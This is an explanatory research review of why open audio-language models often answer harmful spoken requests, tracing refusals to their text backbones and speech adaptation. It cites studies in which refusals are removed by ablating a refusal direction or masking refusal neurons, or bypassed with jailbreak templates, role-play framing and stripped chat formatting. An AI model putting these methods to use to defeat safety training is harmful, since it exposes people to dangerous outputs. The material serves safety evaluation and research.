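# Weak refusals in audio-language models: inherited from the backbone or lost in speech training?

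## How a speech model is built on a text model, and where its refusals come from

An audio-language model, or speech model, is a language model that takes sound as input, including spoken requests. Developers usually start from a text language model, called the backbone, and attach parts that convert sound into a form it can process. The training that follows, called speech adaptation, covers tasks such as transcribing speech, translating it and answering questions about a recording.

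Many downloadable speech models answer spoken requests that they should decline. If someone asks one aloud how to get into a neighbour's email account and it explains, the text model it was built on may have refused such requests until speech adaptation removed that behaviour. Alternatively, the text model may never have refused them, and speech adaptation only let users make the same requests aloud. Testing the finished speech model cannot distinguish these explanations, because the answer is the same in both cases.

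### When a text model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but has not yet been taught to answer questions or decline them. Developers teach it to do both through instruction tuning, in which they collect requests with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. They usually do this by supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on the response only. Many then add preference training, which takes two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning may follow, in which the model generates answers and is trained on a score for each.

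Developers usually mix safety training into instruction tuning and later stages rather than giving it a stage of its own. It consists of examples or preferences chosen to make the model decline harmful requests. Each example is a harmful request with a refusal as the response. To build preference data, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, sampled three answers from a model to each harmful prompt and kept a pair wherever one answer was a refusal and another was unsafe. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair because, by that stage of training, the model never complied with them.

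Safety examples can be a small part of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that went through all of these stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the recipe and reports that it has 2.1 million instruction examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5 percent) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5 percent).

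The Olmo developers released a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) after each training stage, so outsiders can see when the model learns to refuse. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. The instruction-following version did so 3.0 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and 3.9 percent after preference training and reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the three figures were 35.4, 4.8 and 9.8 percent. Nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages reversed some of it.

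Neuwinger and colleagues found the same order in several model families and concluded that safety is "largely acquired at the instruction-tuning stage". On a multilingual set of hostile prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave 19.8 percent unsafe answers as a base model and 0.8 percent after instruction tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions inside models before and after instruction tuning. A direction is a vector in the space of a model's internal activations that separates one kind of input from another. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed much the same, while the one tied to refusal changed, which fits the idea that refusal comes mostly from instruction tuning.

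The rule has exceptions on both sides, and they matter for everything that follows. Some base models hardly comply at all. The base version of Qwen3.5, from Alibaba, gave unsafe answers to only 1.5 percent of the prompts on which Llama's gave 19.8. Developers can also bring this about on purpose: in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular safety reflections to the pretraining text cut a base model's rate from 9.89 percent to 2.92, and a variant of the method cut it to 1.01, all before any fine-tuning. (A low figure for a base model can also mean very little. Llama 3.1's base version scored zero on the unsafe prompts of another test that Neuwinger and colleagues ran, but fewer than half of its replies were fit to score.)

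Instruction tuning does not guarantee refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70 percent of clearly harmful queries in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Its makers have not published their alignment data, so outsiders can only guess at the reason. A word like "Instruct" or "Chat" in a model's name is therefore weak evidence that it refuses harmful queries. The behaviour of the parent checkpoint, the exact set of weights from which a speech model's backbone started, matters more than the name. Several open speech models started from text models with little or no safety training, such as Vicuna or the pretrained Qwen-7B.

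### From sound to answer

Most speech models consist of an audio encoder, a connector and the backbone (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding*). SALMONN, a model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, is a good worked example because *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly all of its dimensions.

Suppose the earlier question about the neighbour's email is now a recording. SALMONN first passes the sound through two audio encoders, one from the speech recogniser Whisper and one, BEATs, for sounds other than speech. Each encoder turns the recording into 50 feature vectors per second. The connector then groups these into windows of 17 frames, about a third of a second, and condenses each window into a single vector of the kind the backbone uses for text tokens. Thirty seconds of audio therefore make 1,500 frames, which the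 connector reduces to 88 vectors. These join the written instruction in one input sequence. The backbone, a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters, produces its answer token by token as it would for typed text, without the system having to write out a transcript.

The encoders and the connector were not trained to decline requests, so the backbone is the likely source of any refusals in the finished model. Foo and Lee (2026) tested this on five speech models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests at the connector and at a series of backbone layers, removed it at one site at a time, and measured how strongly the first token of the model's answer still favored refusal. Removing the direction in the middle and later layers of the backbone sharply reduced this preference for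 refusal, but removing it at the connector had little effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the model they studied most closely, removing a direction computed from typed requests had nearly the same effect on spoken ones.

That is decent evidence that spoken refusals rely on mechanisms from the text model, but it concerns only the first token, and in some of the five models a large shift at that token seldom or never turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Blanking the audio encoder's output also weakened the lean toward refusal, so the audio side plays some part. Foo and Lee assume that the text model was already safety-aligned when the speech parts were added, which is in doubt for many open speech models.

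### What speech adaptation does to the backbone

Developers can treat the backbone in three ways during speech adaptation. The most cautious is to freeze it and train only the connector and sometimes the encoder. DeSTA2.5-Audio freezes its Llama 3.1 backbone and feeds it the connector's output together with a transcript. Such a model processes typed requests with exactly the same weights as the parent checkpoint, so it should still refuse the typed requests that the parent refuses. It may not refuse the same requests when they are spoken, because the connector's vectors may differ from the text tokens on which the backbone learned to refuse.

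A second way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ is a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it has 25 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ has eight rows and $B$ has eight columns, so together they have 80,000 entries. SALMONN uses rank 8 on two kinds of matrix in the backbone's attention layers. Its connector and LoRA together have about 33 million trainable parameters, 0.24 percent of the model.

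The small number of parameters is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. After two rounds of speech training, SALMONN sometimes ignored its instructions and responded as if it had been asked to do a common training task, such as transcription. Tang and colleagues could restore storytelling and question answering just by lowering $s$, but performance on the trained tasks fell considerably. This shows that a small set of added weights can suppress abilities the backbone still has, and it might suppress refusals too.

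The third option is full training, which can change every weight in the backbone. Models that convert speech into discrete tokens and add these to the vocabulary, such as SpeechGPT, typically train the language model directly on sequences containing those tokens. The backbone's old behaviour is then protected only to the extent that the training data reinforces it.

Speech training data seldom reinforces refusals. SALMONN's main round of instruction tuning used about 2.3 million samples from twelve tasks, including speech recognition, emotion recognition, speaker verification and questions about music, but none of the tasks was declining a request. Peng and colleagues describe a final phase of preference training that some speech models go through, which could in principle include safety. However, their overview of ten models lists this phase for only two, and they note that the field has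 given it little attention. The usual speech adaptation is therefore unlikely to supply refusals that the parent text model lacked, but measurements are needed to determine whether it removes refusals that the parent had.

### How researchers count harmful answers

Researchers usually test refusals by taking harmful questions from a text benchmark, converting them to audio with a speech synthesiser, playing the clips to the model and having another language model judge the answers. Foo and Lee rendered 588 harmful prompts in one fixed synthetic voice. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 100 unsafe prompts in each of fourteen categories, also in a single neutral voice, and compared spoken and written versions of the same requests. Synthetic speech keeps accent and recording quality constant, but the results may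 not carry over to people talking into a phone. Foo and Lee list human recordings as untested.

The judge also adds uncertainty. When Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-mark a sample of answers to harmful prompts, the new marks matched the original judge's 71 and 74 percent of the time. Rates from different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

The result of such a test is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers mostly call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, even where the "attack" is a plain question. There are two ways to count it. Suppose a test puts each of $n$ questions to the model $K$ times, and let $h_{ik}$ be 1 if attempt $k$ at question $i$ gets a harmful answer and 0 if not. Then

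$$\text{per attempt} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_{ik}, \qquad \text{per question} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k} h_{ik}.$$

The first is the ordinary average, which Latif and colleagues use. The second counts a question as a success if any attempt succeeds, whether the attempts are repeated samples, different voices or different wordings.

The rate of harmful answers per attempt can differ widely from the rate per question, which counts every question that gets at least one harmful answer. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with five attempts each, one model answers the same ten questions every time and refuses the other ninety. It gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, so its rate is 10 percent per attempt and 10 percent per question. A second model gives one harmful answer to each of fifty questions. Its rate per attempt is also 10 percent, but its rate per question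 is 50 percent.

Testing a speech model more times per question than its text model can make it look less safe even when the two behave identically. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of answering a harmful question on each try. If the text model is tested once per question, its expected rate is 10 percent. If the speech model is tested in five voices, and a question counts as answered when the model answers it in any voice, its expected rate is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 percent, assuming the tries are independent. The 31-point gap comes from the extra tries rather than from speech adaptation.

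### Lost refusals and missing ones need different repairs

If speech adaptation weakens refusals, it makes sense for developers to protect them by freezing the backbone, penalising the model for drifting from its original outputs, or blending the new weights with the old ones afterwards. These methods all keep the model close to where it started, so if it already answered harmful requests, it will keep answering them. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tries to make refusals more robust in advance by adding safety training before instruction tuning, then tests them by fine-tuning the model on 9,000 general examples with no safety content.

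A model that lacks refusals has to be trained to refuse, and this training can quickly make it refuse harmless prompts too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), training on refusals alone brought five text models close to their maximum refusal rate on harmful prompts within a few steps. By step 10, three of the five also refused more than 80 percent of harmless prompts. Adding helpful examples restored some of the models' ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. With 95 percent benign examples and 5 percent refusals, one of the models, ALLaM, refused 92.4 percent of harmful prompts and 17.7 percent of harmless ones. The best mixture varied from model to model.

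Training on refusal examples should lower a speech model's harmful-answer rate whether the model lost its refusals or never had any. The success of this safety training is therefore not evidence of an earlier loss. That evidence can only come from testing the parent checkpoint.

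## What it means that a backbone was never safety-trained

Where nobody has tested a parent checkpoint, its training history is the next best evidence of how it handled harmful requests. But a model that was never safety-trained may still refuse some of them. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, also summarises each tested model's training. It reports that the developers of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 took no specific safety measures, yet the model gave harmful answers to only 46.0 percent of the plain requests. The rate was 49.5 percent for Koala 7B, even though its developers had added hostile prompts to its training data to make it safer.

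### Vicuna's second-hand refusals

The Vicuna Team (2023) made the chat model Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. The team removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples but describes no step meant to teach refusal. It wrote that Vicuna "has not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety or mitigate potential toxicity or bias". The online demo used OpenAI's moderation service to screen what users typed, but this filter was separate from the model, so anyone who downloaded the weights got Vicuna without it.

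Vicuna could still learn to refuse by training on ChatGPT's refusals. If someone asked ChatGPT how to get into a neighbour's email account and shared the exchange, the refusal became a training example like any other. As is usual in supervised fine-tuning, the team computed the training loss only on the chatbot's words, so training makes Vicuna more likely to answer a similar request with the words of a ChatGPT refusal. Second-hand refusals are refusals that a model learns by imitating another model's answers, without safety training of its own.

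The team kept the dataset private, so outsiders don't know how many refusals the 70,000 conversations contained. Koala's makers took some of their hostile prompts from ShareGPT, so it did contain such prompts. It may also have contained conversations in which a user talked ChatGPT into complying, and the loss treats those answers like any others.

Three benchmarks put harmful requests to Vicuna without any jailbreak. In *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), three annotators judged six models' answers to 939 risky questions. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics and uses a fine-tuned language model as the judge. HarmBench has separate scores for plain requests and requests that come with context. The latter tend to be more specific and harder to answer with a web search. The table gives harmful-answer rates in percent. The June 2023 version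 of GPT-3.5 Turbo stands in for the ChatGPT that Vicuna imitated.

| Model | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, with context | Do-Not-Answer | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 52.0 | 5.5 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.5 | 43.0 | 1.5 | 27 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 7.0 | 34.0 | not tested | no figure |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 14 |

All four models date from 2023, so these rates describe that generation and say little about chat models today. They are also comparable only within a column. The annotators for Do-Not-Answer counted general advice with a suitable disclaimer as safe, whereas Xie and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it helped with the request, whatever disclaimer came with it. Their 44 topics also include legal advice, which most models give freely. (The Vicuna versions differ too: v1.3 in Do-Not-Answer, and v1.5, which starts from Llama 2, in the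 other two.)

Vicuna 7B gave more harmful answers than Llama-2-7B-Chat on every test, but its rates were always close to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it had imitated. Vicuna 13B gave harmful answers to 13.5 percent of HarmBench's plain requests, a lower rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo's and about the same as Baichuan 2 13B's 12.5 percent. Baichuan's developers had filtered the pretraining data, tried to provoke bad answers by hand, and run reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness. On plain requests, then, refusals learned by imitating another model can work about as well as those from some deliberate safety training.

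Vicuna's and Qwen's refusals hold up less well when the wording changes. When the same HarmBench requests were put into jailbreak templates that people had written and shared, the share Vicuna 7B complied with rose from 21.5 to 47.5 percent. Qwen-7B-Chat's rose from 7.0 to 28.4 percent, while Llama-2-7B-Chat's was 0.1 percent. Xie and colleagues found that phrasing a request as role play raised Vicuna's compliance rate by 19 percentage points, while phrasing it as a question lowered the rate by 8.

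Vicuna also differed from the commercial models in how it declined. In Do-Not-Answer, the commercial models mostly declined outright or pleaded inability ("as an AI language model, I do not have access..."). Vicuna pleaded inability too, but it disputed the question's premise more often than it declined outright.

### Pretrained Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat

Alibaba released two text models in 2023 whose names are easy to confuse. Qwen-7B is the base model, and Qwen-7B-Chat is the same model after instruction tuning. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) describes how the company made each.

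Qwen-7B's developers trained it to predict text, using 2.4 trillion tokens. To filter web text, they scored it with several models, including some for identifying offensive or inappropriate content. They also mixed "high-quality instruction data" into pretraining to improve performance on tasks for which the model had few or no examples. In describing the data, they do not state how much instruction data they added or whether it included any harmful instructions or refusals. They describe pretrained models in general as not aligned with human behaviour and mostly unsuitable as assistants.

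Qwen-7B-Chat is the base model fine-tuned on conversations, including data annotated for "safety concerns such as violence, bias, and pornography". The fine-tuning ran for 4,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or about half a million sequences, counting any repeats. The conversations used ChatML, a format that marks which text is the system prompt, the user's words or the assistant's.

Bai and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on annotators' preferences scores the answers. It is less clear whether the 7-billion-parameter model went through it. Their human ranking of the models' answers included the 14-billion-parameter model both with and without RLHF, but the smaller one only in its supervised version. The safest reading is that Qwen-7B-Chat was trained on some deliberate safety examples and perhaps on nothing after that.

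The 7.0 percent in the table is therefore for Qwen-7B-Chat and is not direct evidence about pretrained Qwen-7B, the starting point of Qwen-Audio. The vision-language model Qwen-VL-Chat provides indirect evidence. HarmBench lists it as built from pretrained Qwen-7B with no specific safety measures, but notes that it still refuses plain requests for egregious things. Those refusals could have come from Qwen-7B's pretraining or from the data that taught the model to handle images. If they came from pretraining, Qwen-7B already had some tendency to refuse before any audio training.

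### Base models that refuse

The base models tested in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) could internally distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before anyone had trained them to refuse. The experiments took the internal direction tied to refusal in chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, where harmful prompts already activated it and harmless ones did not. This finding is in some tension with the assumption, common until 2024, that base models do not refuse. The paper itself states that assumption, reasoning that base models do not follow instructions by default and so do not decline harmful ones.

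*Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post from later that year, tested whether base models act on the difference by giving 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The models always chose the most likely next token, and an answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful instructions and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both kinds of model refused only 3 percent of harmless requests.

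ChatGPT's refusals, which had spread across the web and into training data, could explain why two of the three models refused requests. Those two, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, were trained after ChatGPT's release. But LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the requests, and its web data all predates November 2022. Many of its refusals were classified as incompetent, meaning that the model claimed not to understand or not to know how. Such sentences are common online and don't come from safety training.

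The Vicuna Team built its early versions on LLaMA 1 7B, so some of Vicuna's tendency to refuse may predate its training on ChatGPT conversations. The post still has evidence that the tuning changed a lot. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna 7B v1.1 came with long, moralising explanations. Removing a refusal direction computed from Vicuna's own activations stopped Vicuna from refusing, but the technique failed on LLaMA. In Gemma and Qwen, it also worked on the base models, which suggests that chat tuning strengthened a mechanism they already used.

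Later work has found refusals in more base models, at widely varying rates. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), which used 200 harmful requests, the base version of Ministral refused 29.5 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 47.5 percent and a Qwen model 97.5 percent. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different set of requests and measured refusal rates of 15.63 percent for Mistral 7B, 35.15 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 48.04 percent for Llama 3 8B.

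Yu and colleagues also searched each base model for the neurons responsible for refusal. They learned an on-off mask over the neurons to find a small set that refuses when run alone and whose removal leaves a model that complies. The set made up less than one percent of each model. Switching it off raised the harmful-answer rate on HarmBench from 48.43 to 91.19 percent for Llama, from 32.70 to 88.68 percent for Qwen and from 42.14 to 88.05 percent for Mistral. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect. These weak refusals therefore depend on a small, specific part of each model.

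Developers sometimes put refusals into pretraining data deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset called RefuseWeb, for which developers rewrote web texts that scored worst for harm into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. A model pretrained on these dialogues is still a base model by the usual definition, though its developers have trained it to refuse. Newer Qwen models may have seen refusals in pretraining for a different reason. Commenters on the forum post pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data includes text written by earlier Qwen models, which could have contained chat-style refusals. A high refusal rate in a recent Qwen base model is therefore poor evidence about the Qwen-7B of 2023.

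Base models still give harmful answers more often than chat models do. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the two on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of them, and the chat version gave none. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4 percent and 2.1 percent.

### Why the prompt matters so much

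A base model continues whatever document it appears to be in. The same request can open a chatbot transcript, a crime novel or a forum thread, and refusals are much more common in some of these than in others. As a simplified picture, let $x$ be the whole prompt, with any labels or examples around the request, and let $c$ range over kinds of document:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{refusal} \mid x, c)$$

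Suppose harmful requests are refused 60 percent of the time in chatbot transcripts and 5 percent of the time in other text. If the prompt makes it 90 percent likely that the text is a chatbot transcript, the model refuses 54.5 percent of the time. If the prompt makes that only 10 percent likely, the same weights produce a refusal 10.5 percent of the time.

A chat template, the fixed set of labels and markers placed around a request, is strong evidence that the document is a transcript. One commenter on the forum post tested Pythia 12B, a base model whose training data is public. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant" around each request, Pythia refused 13 percent of harmful requests. With Vicuna's opening text, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though many refusals were of the incompetent kind. That text does not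 mention safety; it only makes clear that an AI assistant is speaking, and AI assistants often decline requests. The post's own tests of LLaMA left this text out so that the prompt itself would not cause refusals.

Worked examples in the prompt should have the same effect, more directly. If the prompt contains three exchanges in which an assistant explains how to do something illegal, the most likely continuation is a fourth, whereas three refusals would make another refusal more likely. A base model's harmful-answer rate therefore means little unless the researchers also publish the prompt.

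Whether a base model complies with an unsafe request can depend on the punctuation and line breaks at the start of its response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a test in which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model received 200 unsafe prompts and had to continue from a short, fixed opening. With "Okay" followed by a comma, 42.4 percent of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.2 percent when "Okay" came after a blank line and had no comma. When the opening was "I'm sorry", the model refused both safe and unsafe requests, including a harmless question about stopping a Python program.

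Chat models' refusals also depend on the prompt, but some models' much less than others'. When Xie and colleagues removed the formatting markers that Llama-2-7B-Chat had seen in training, its harmful-answer rate rose from 14 to 44 percent, higher than Vicuna's. Llama 3 8B's rate stayed at 22 percent. Llama-2-7B-Chat had about as much safety training as any open model of its time, but a formatting mistake could still make it look as if it had very little.

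### Four grades of safety training

Safety training is a matter of degree, so we can sort text models into four grades by what their training after pretraining contained. "No refusals" means the training data had no examples of declining, or almost none. "Second-hand refusals" means the data had some, but only because another model wrote the answers. "Light alignment" means the developers chose examples to make the model decline, usually in a single stage of training. "Full safety training" adds preference training or reinforcement learning aimed at safety, along with attempts to provoke failures and fix them.

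Llama 2's chat models are a well-documented example of the last grade. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers collected a few thousand demonstrations of safe responses and noticed early on that the model was generalising from them. They then switched to reinforcement learning. For this stage, they trained a reward model on human judgements of safety and mixed hostile prompts in with the other training prompts. The table lists one model for each grade, with its harmful-answer rate on HarmBench's plain requests.

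| Grade | Example | Harmful-answer rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals (nearest case) | Zephyr 7B | 83.0 |
| Second-hand refusals | Vicuna 7B | 21.5 |
| Light alignment | Qwen-7B-Chat | 7.0 |
| Full safety training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 |

Zephyr's makers tuned a base Mistral model for helpfulness and did not train it to avoid harmful outputs. The rates fall with each row only because of which models the table includes. Koala 7B belongs under light alignment and gave more than twice as many harmful answers as Vicuna 7B. Baichuan 2 7B belongs under full safety training, and its rate of 14.0 percent is double Qwen-7B-Chat's. The grade is a reasonable first guess for an untested model, but a measured rate should override it.

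The boundaries between these labels are also blurry. Suppose someone tunes a base model on 3,000 everyday instructions, and 15 of the responses are refusals. That is about the same share of refusals as in the Olmo 3 instruction mix, but far fewer examples.

There is good reason to expect those 15 refusals to matter. The base model may already decline a third or half of harmful requests once the prompt looks like a chat, so the tuning would strengthen an existing tendency. Whether a model declines also depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. In the experiments on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, making the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmful-answer rate from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. The chat and base versions differed most in the probabilities they gave to those first tokens. A little training that makes such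 an opening more likely could therefore make the model refuse much more often. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested a related hypothesis, that pretraining already teaches a model to understand a request, by tuning base models on responses with the instructions removed.

But the other 2,985 examples all teach the model to start helping at once. Fifteen refusals can cover only a few of the topics on which a model might do harm, and the model may not generalise from them as Llama 2 did from a few thousand. Its harmful-answer rate could plausibly be close to either Vicuna's or Zephyr's.

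Its grade depends on where the refusals came from. If ChatGPT wrote the 3,000 responses and some happened to be refusals, the refusals are second-hand. If the developers included them so that the model would decline requests, it is light alignment. These grades differ by the developers' intentions, but the same data, used in the same way, would produce the same model whatever they intended. The number of refusals and the range of topics they cover are more useful for predicting behaviour, but developers seldom publish either.

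Pretrained Qwen-7B is a real example of a model that is hard to classify. It had no chat tuning, which would put it under "no refusals", but its developers included instruction data of unknown size and content in its pretraining. If that data contained refusals, the model would be closer to the second-hand grade or even to light alignment. The technical report does not settle this, but anyone with the weights could test it by giving the model harmful requests in several prompt formats and counting how many it answers.

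## Which checkpoint each open speech model started from

To tell whether speech adaptation weakened a model's refusals, researchers need to know which text model its developers started from. Papers often give this in a single line in the section on training settings, and some give only part of it.

### Parents and siblings

A speech model's parent checkpoint is the set of weights its backbone had when speech adaptation began. The speech model may also have sibling checkpoints, which were trained from the same pretrained weights but are not its ancestors. Siblings share only their pretraining with the speech model. Most safety training comes later, so a sibling may refuse reliably even if the parent seldom does.

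Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024) made Meta's Spirit LM by continuing the pretraining of the base version of Llama 2 7B on a mixture of text and speech. Llama-2-7B-Chat also derives from that base model, but Spirit LM was not built from it. The rates reported earlier for the base and chat models differ by almost 69 points, so a comparison of Spirit LM with the chat model would include a gap that existed before any speech training.

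A model family's name does not show which version the developers started from. Alibaba titled one 2023 release "Introducing Qwen-7B: Open foundation and human-aligned models", so "Qwen-7B" can mean the base model alone or both the base and human-aligned models. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built LLaMA-Omni 2 on Qwen2.5, not Llama, despite its name, and their abstract's phrase "the Qwen2.5 series models" could mean base or instruction-tuned versions.

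Even the word "pre-trained" does not show whether a speech model started from a base model or a chat model. It usually means a base model, but Tang and colleagues apply it to Vicuna, a chat model. In papers on speech models it may mean only that the component had already been trained.

A model's own paper is a more reliable source for its backbone than another team's summary. *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the backbones of three earlier speech models as Alpaca for SALMONN, Qwen Chat for Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2 Instruct for Qwen2-Audio. The models' own papers list Vicuna for SALMONN, pretrained Qwen-7B for Qwen-Audio-Chat, and Qwen-7B, with no version specified, for Qwen2-Audio. A reader who relied on the summary would wrongly conclude that Qwen-Audio-Chat's backbone had been trained on the safety examples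 used for Qwen-7B-Chat.

### Qwen-Audio

In *Qwen-Audio*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023) initialised the backbone with "pre-trained weights derived from Qwen-7B" and the audio encoder with weights from the speech recogniser Whisper. They then trained the model in two stages, freezing a different part in each.

Qwen-Audio is the model released after the first stage of training, which kept the backbone frozen and updated only the 640-million-parameter encoder. The training data covered more than 30 tasks, including transcription, translation, emotion recognition and identifying musical instruments.

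In the second stage, which produced Qwen-Audio-Chat, the team froze the encoder and trained only the backbone, on 20,000 instruction examples. For the examples about audio, they wrote demonstrations of each task by hand, then had GPT-3.5 generate more questions and answers from the recordings' text labels. In one published example, the user asks what a speaker said and then what mood the person is in. Other examples are pure text, added so the model could also handle typed conversation.

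Qwen-Audio-Chat therefore derives from the pretrained Qwen-7B, not from Qwen-7B-Chat, which was separately derived from the same model. The word "pre-trained" is weak evidence by itself, but the backbone's name also lacks "Chat", and Chu and colleagues describe instruction tuning as the step that turns their model into a chat model. Qwen-VL-Chat, the vision model, also derives from Qwen-7B.

After the two models split from their shared base, Qwen-7B-Chat had much longer instruction tuning than Qwen-Audio-Chat, and its tuning included safety examples. Chu and colleagues mention no safety examples among the 20,000 used for Qwen-Audio-Chat, but they do not describe the content of the pure-text part, which could have contained some refusals. The answers from GPT-3.5 probably contained few, because the questions were about recordings and not about how to do something harmful.

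Anyone can check which checkpoint Qwen-Audio started from, because the weights are public. The first training stage did not change the backbone, so its weights should be identical to the original checkpoint's. Comparing them with the weights of both Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat would show which one it came from.

### Qwen2-Audio

Qwen2-Audio's starting checkpoint is less certain. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write that the model "still incorporates" Qwen-7B, and they cite the 2023 report on the first Qwen models. The "2" in the name therefore seems to refer to the generation of Alibaba's speech model, not of the backbone. The researchers do not say whether they used the base or the chat version, or which parts of the model they trained at each stage.

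The base version remains the better guess. The word "still" suggests the same starting point as before, and the order of training is similar, with audio pretraining followed by instruction tuning to produce a chat model. These are only two hints, and the evidence is weaker than for Qwen-Audio, whose paper at least describes the weights as pretrained. The model's size can't distinguish the base version from the chat version, because instruction tuning doesn't change the number of weights.

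The weights themselves could provide better evidence. Let $\theta_B$ be the weights of the base model, $\theta_C = \theta_B + v$ those of the chat model, and $u$ the change that speech adaptation made to the backbone. If the speech model started from the base model, its backbone is $\theta_S = \theta_B + u$, and the squared distances to the two candidates are

$$\|\theta_S-\theta_B\|^2=\|u\|^2, \qquad \|\theta_S-\theta_C\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v.$$

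The base model is closer unless $u\cdot v$ exceeds half of $\|v\|^2$, which would require speech adaptation to have moved the weights more than halfway towards the chat model along the direction of $v$. Separate rounds of training on different data are unlikely to overlap that much, though some overlap is plausible because both include some instruction tuning. By the same reasoning, the chat model should be closer if it was the parent. The test works only if one of the two candidates is the parent.

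Qwen2-Audio also went through a stage that Qwen-Audio did not. After instruction tuning, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. Human annotators supplied a good answer $y_w$ and a bad answer $y_l$ to each input $x$, which included audio. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

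Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from the start of the stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely than the copy does.

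DPO would have taught Qwen2-Audio to refuse if some of the inputs were harmful requests and the good answers were refusals. Chu and colleagues say this stage was meant to improve factuality and "adherence to desired behavior", which could include declining requests, but they do not list the topics of the answer pairs. A low harmful-answer rate in Qwen2-Audio could therefore come from its parent model, from DPO or from the instruction tuning in between.

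### SALMONN

SALMONN started from Vicuna 13B, a chat model that had already learned refusals from another model's outputs. Tang and colleagues do not say which version they used, but they describe Vicuna as a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. That fits the versions before v1.5 somewhat better, because v1.5 starts from Llama 2.

They froze Vicuna's weights and the two audio encoders and trained only the connector and the LoRA matrices. Training began with speech recognition and audio captioning, followed by the twelve-task instruction tuning described earlier. To restore the abilities that this tuning had suppressed, they lowered the LoRA scaling factor, had the model generate twelve stories about audio clips, and trained it on one story per step for twelve steps.

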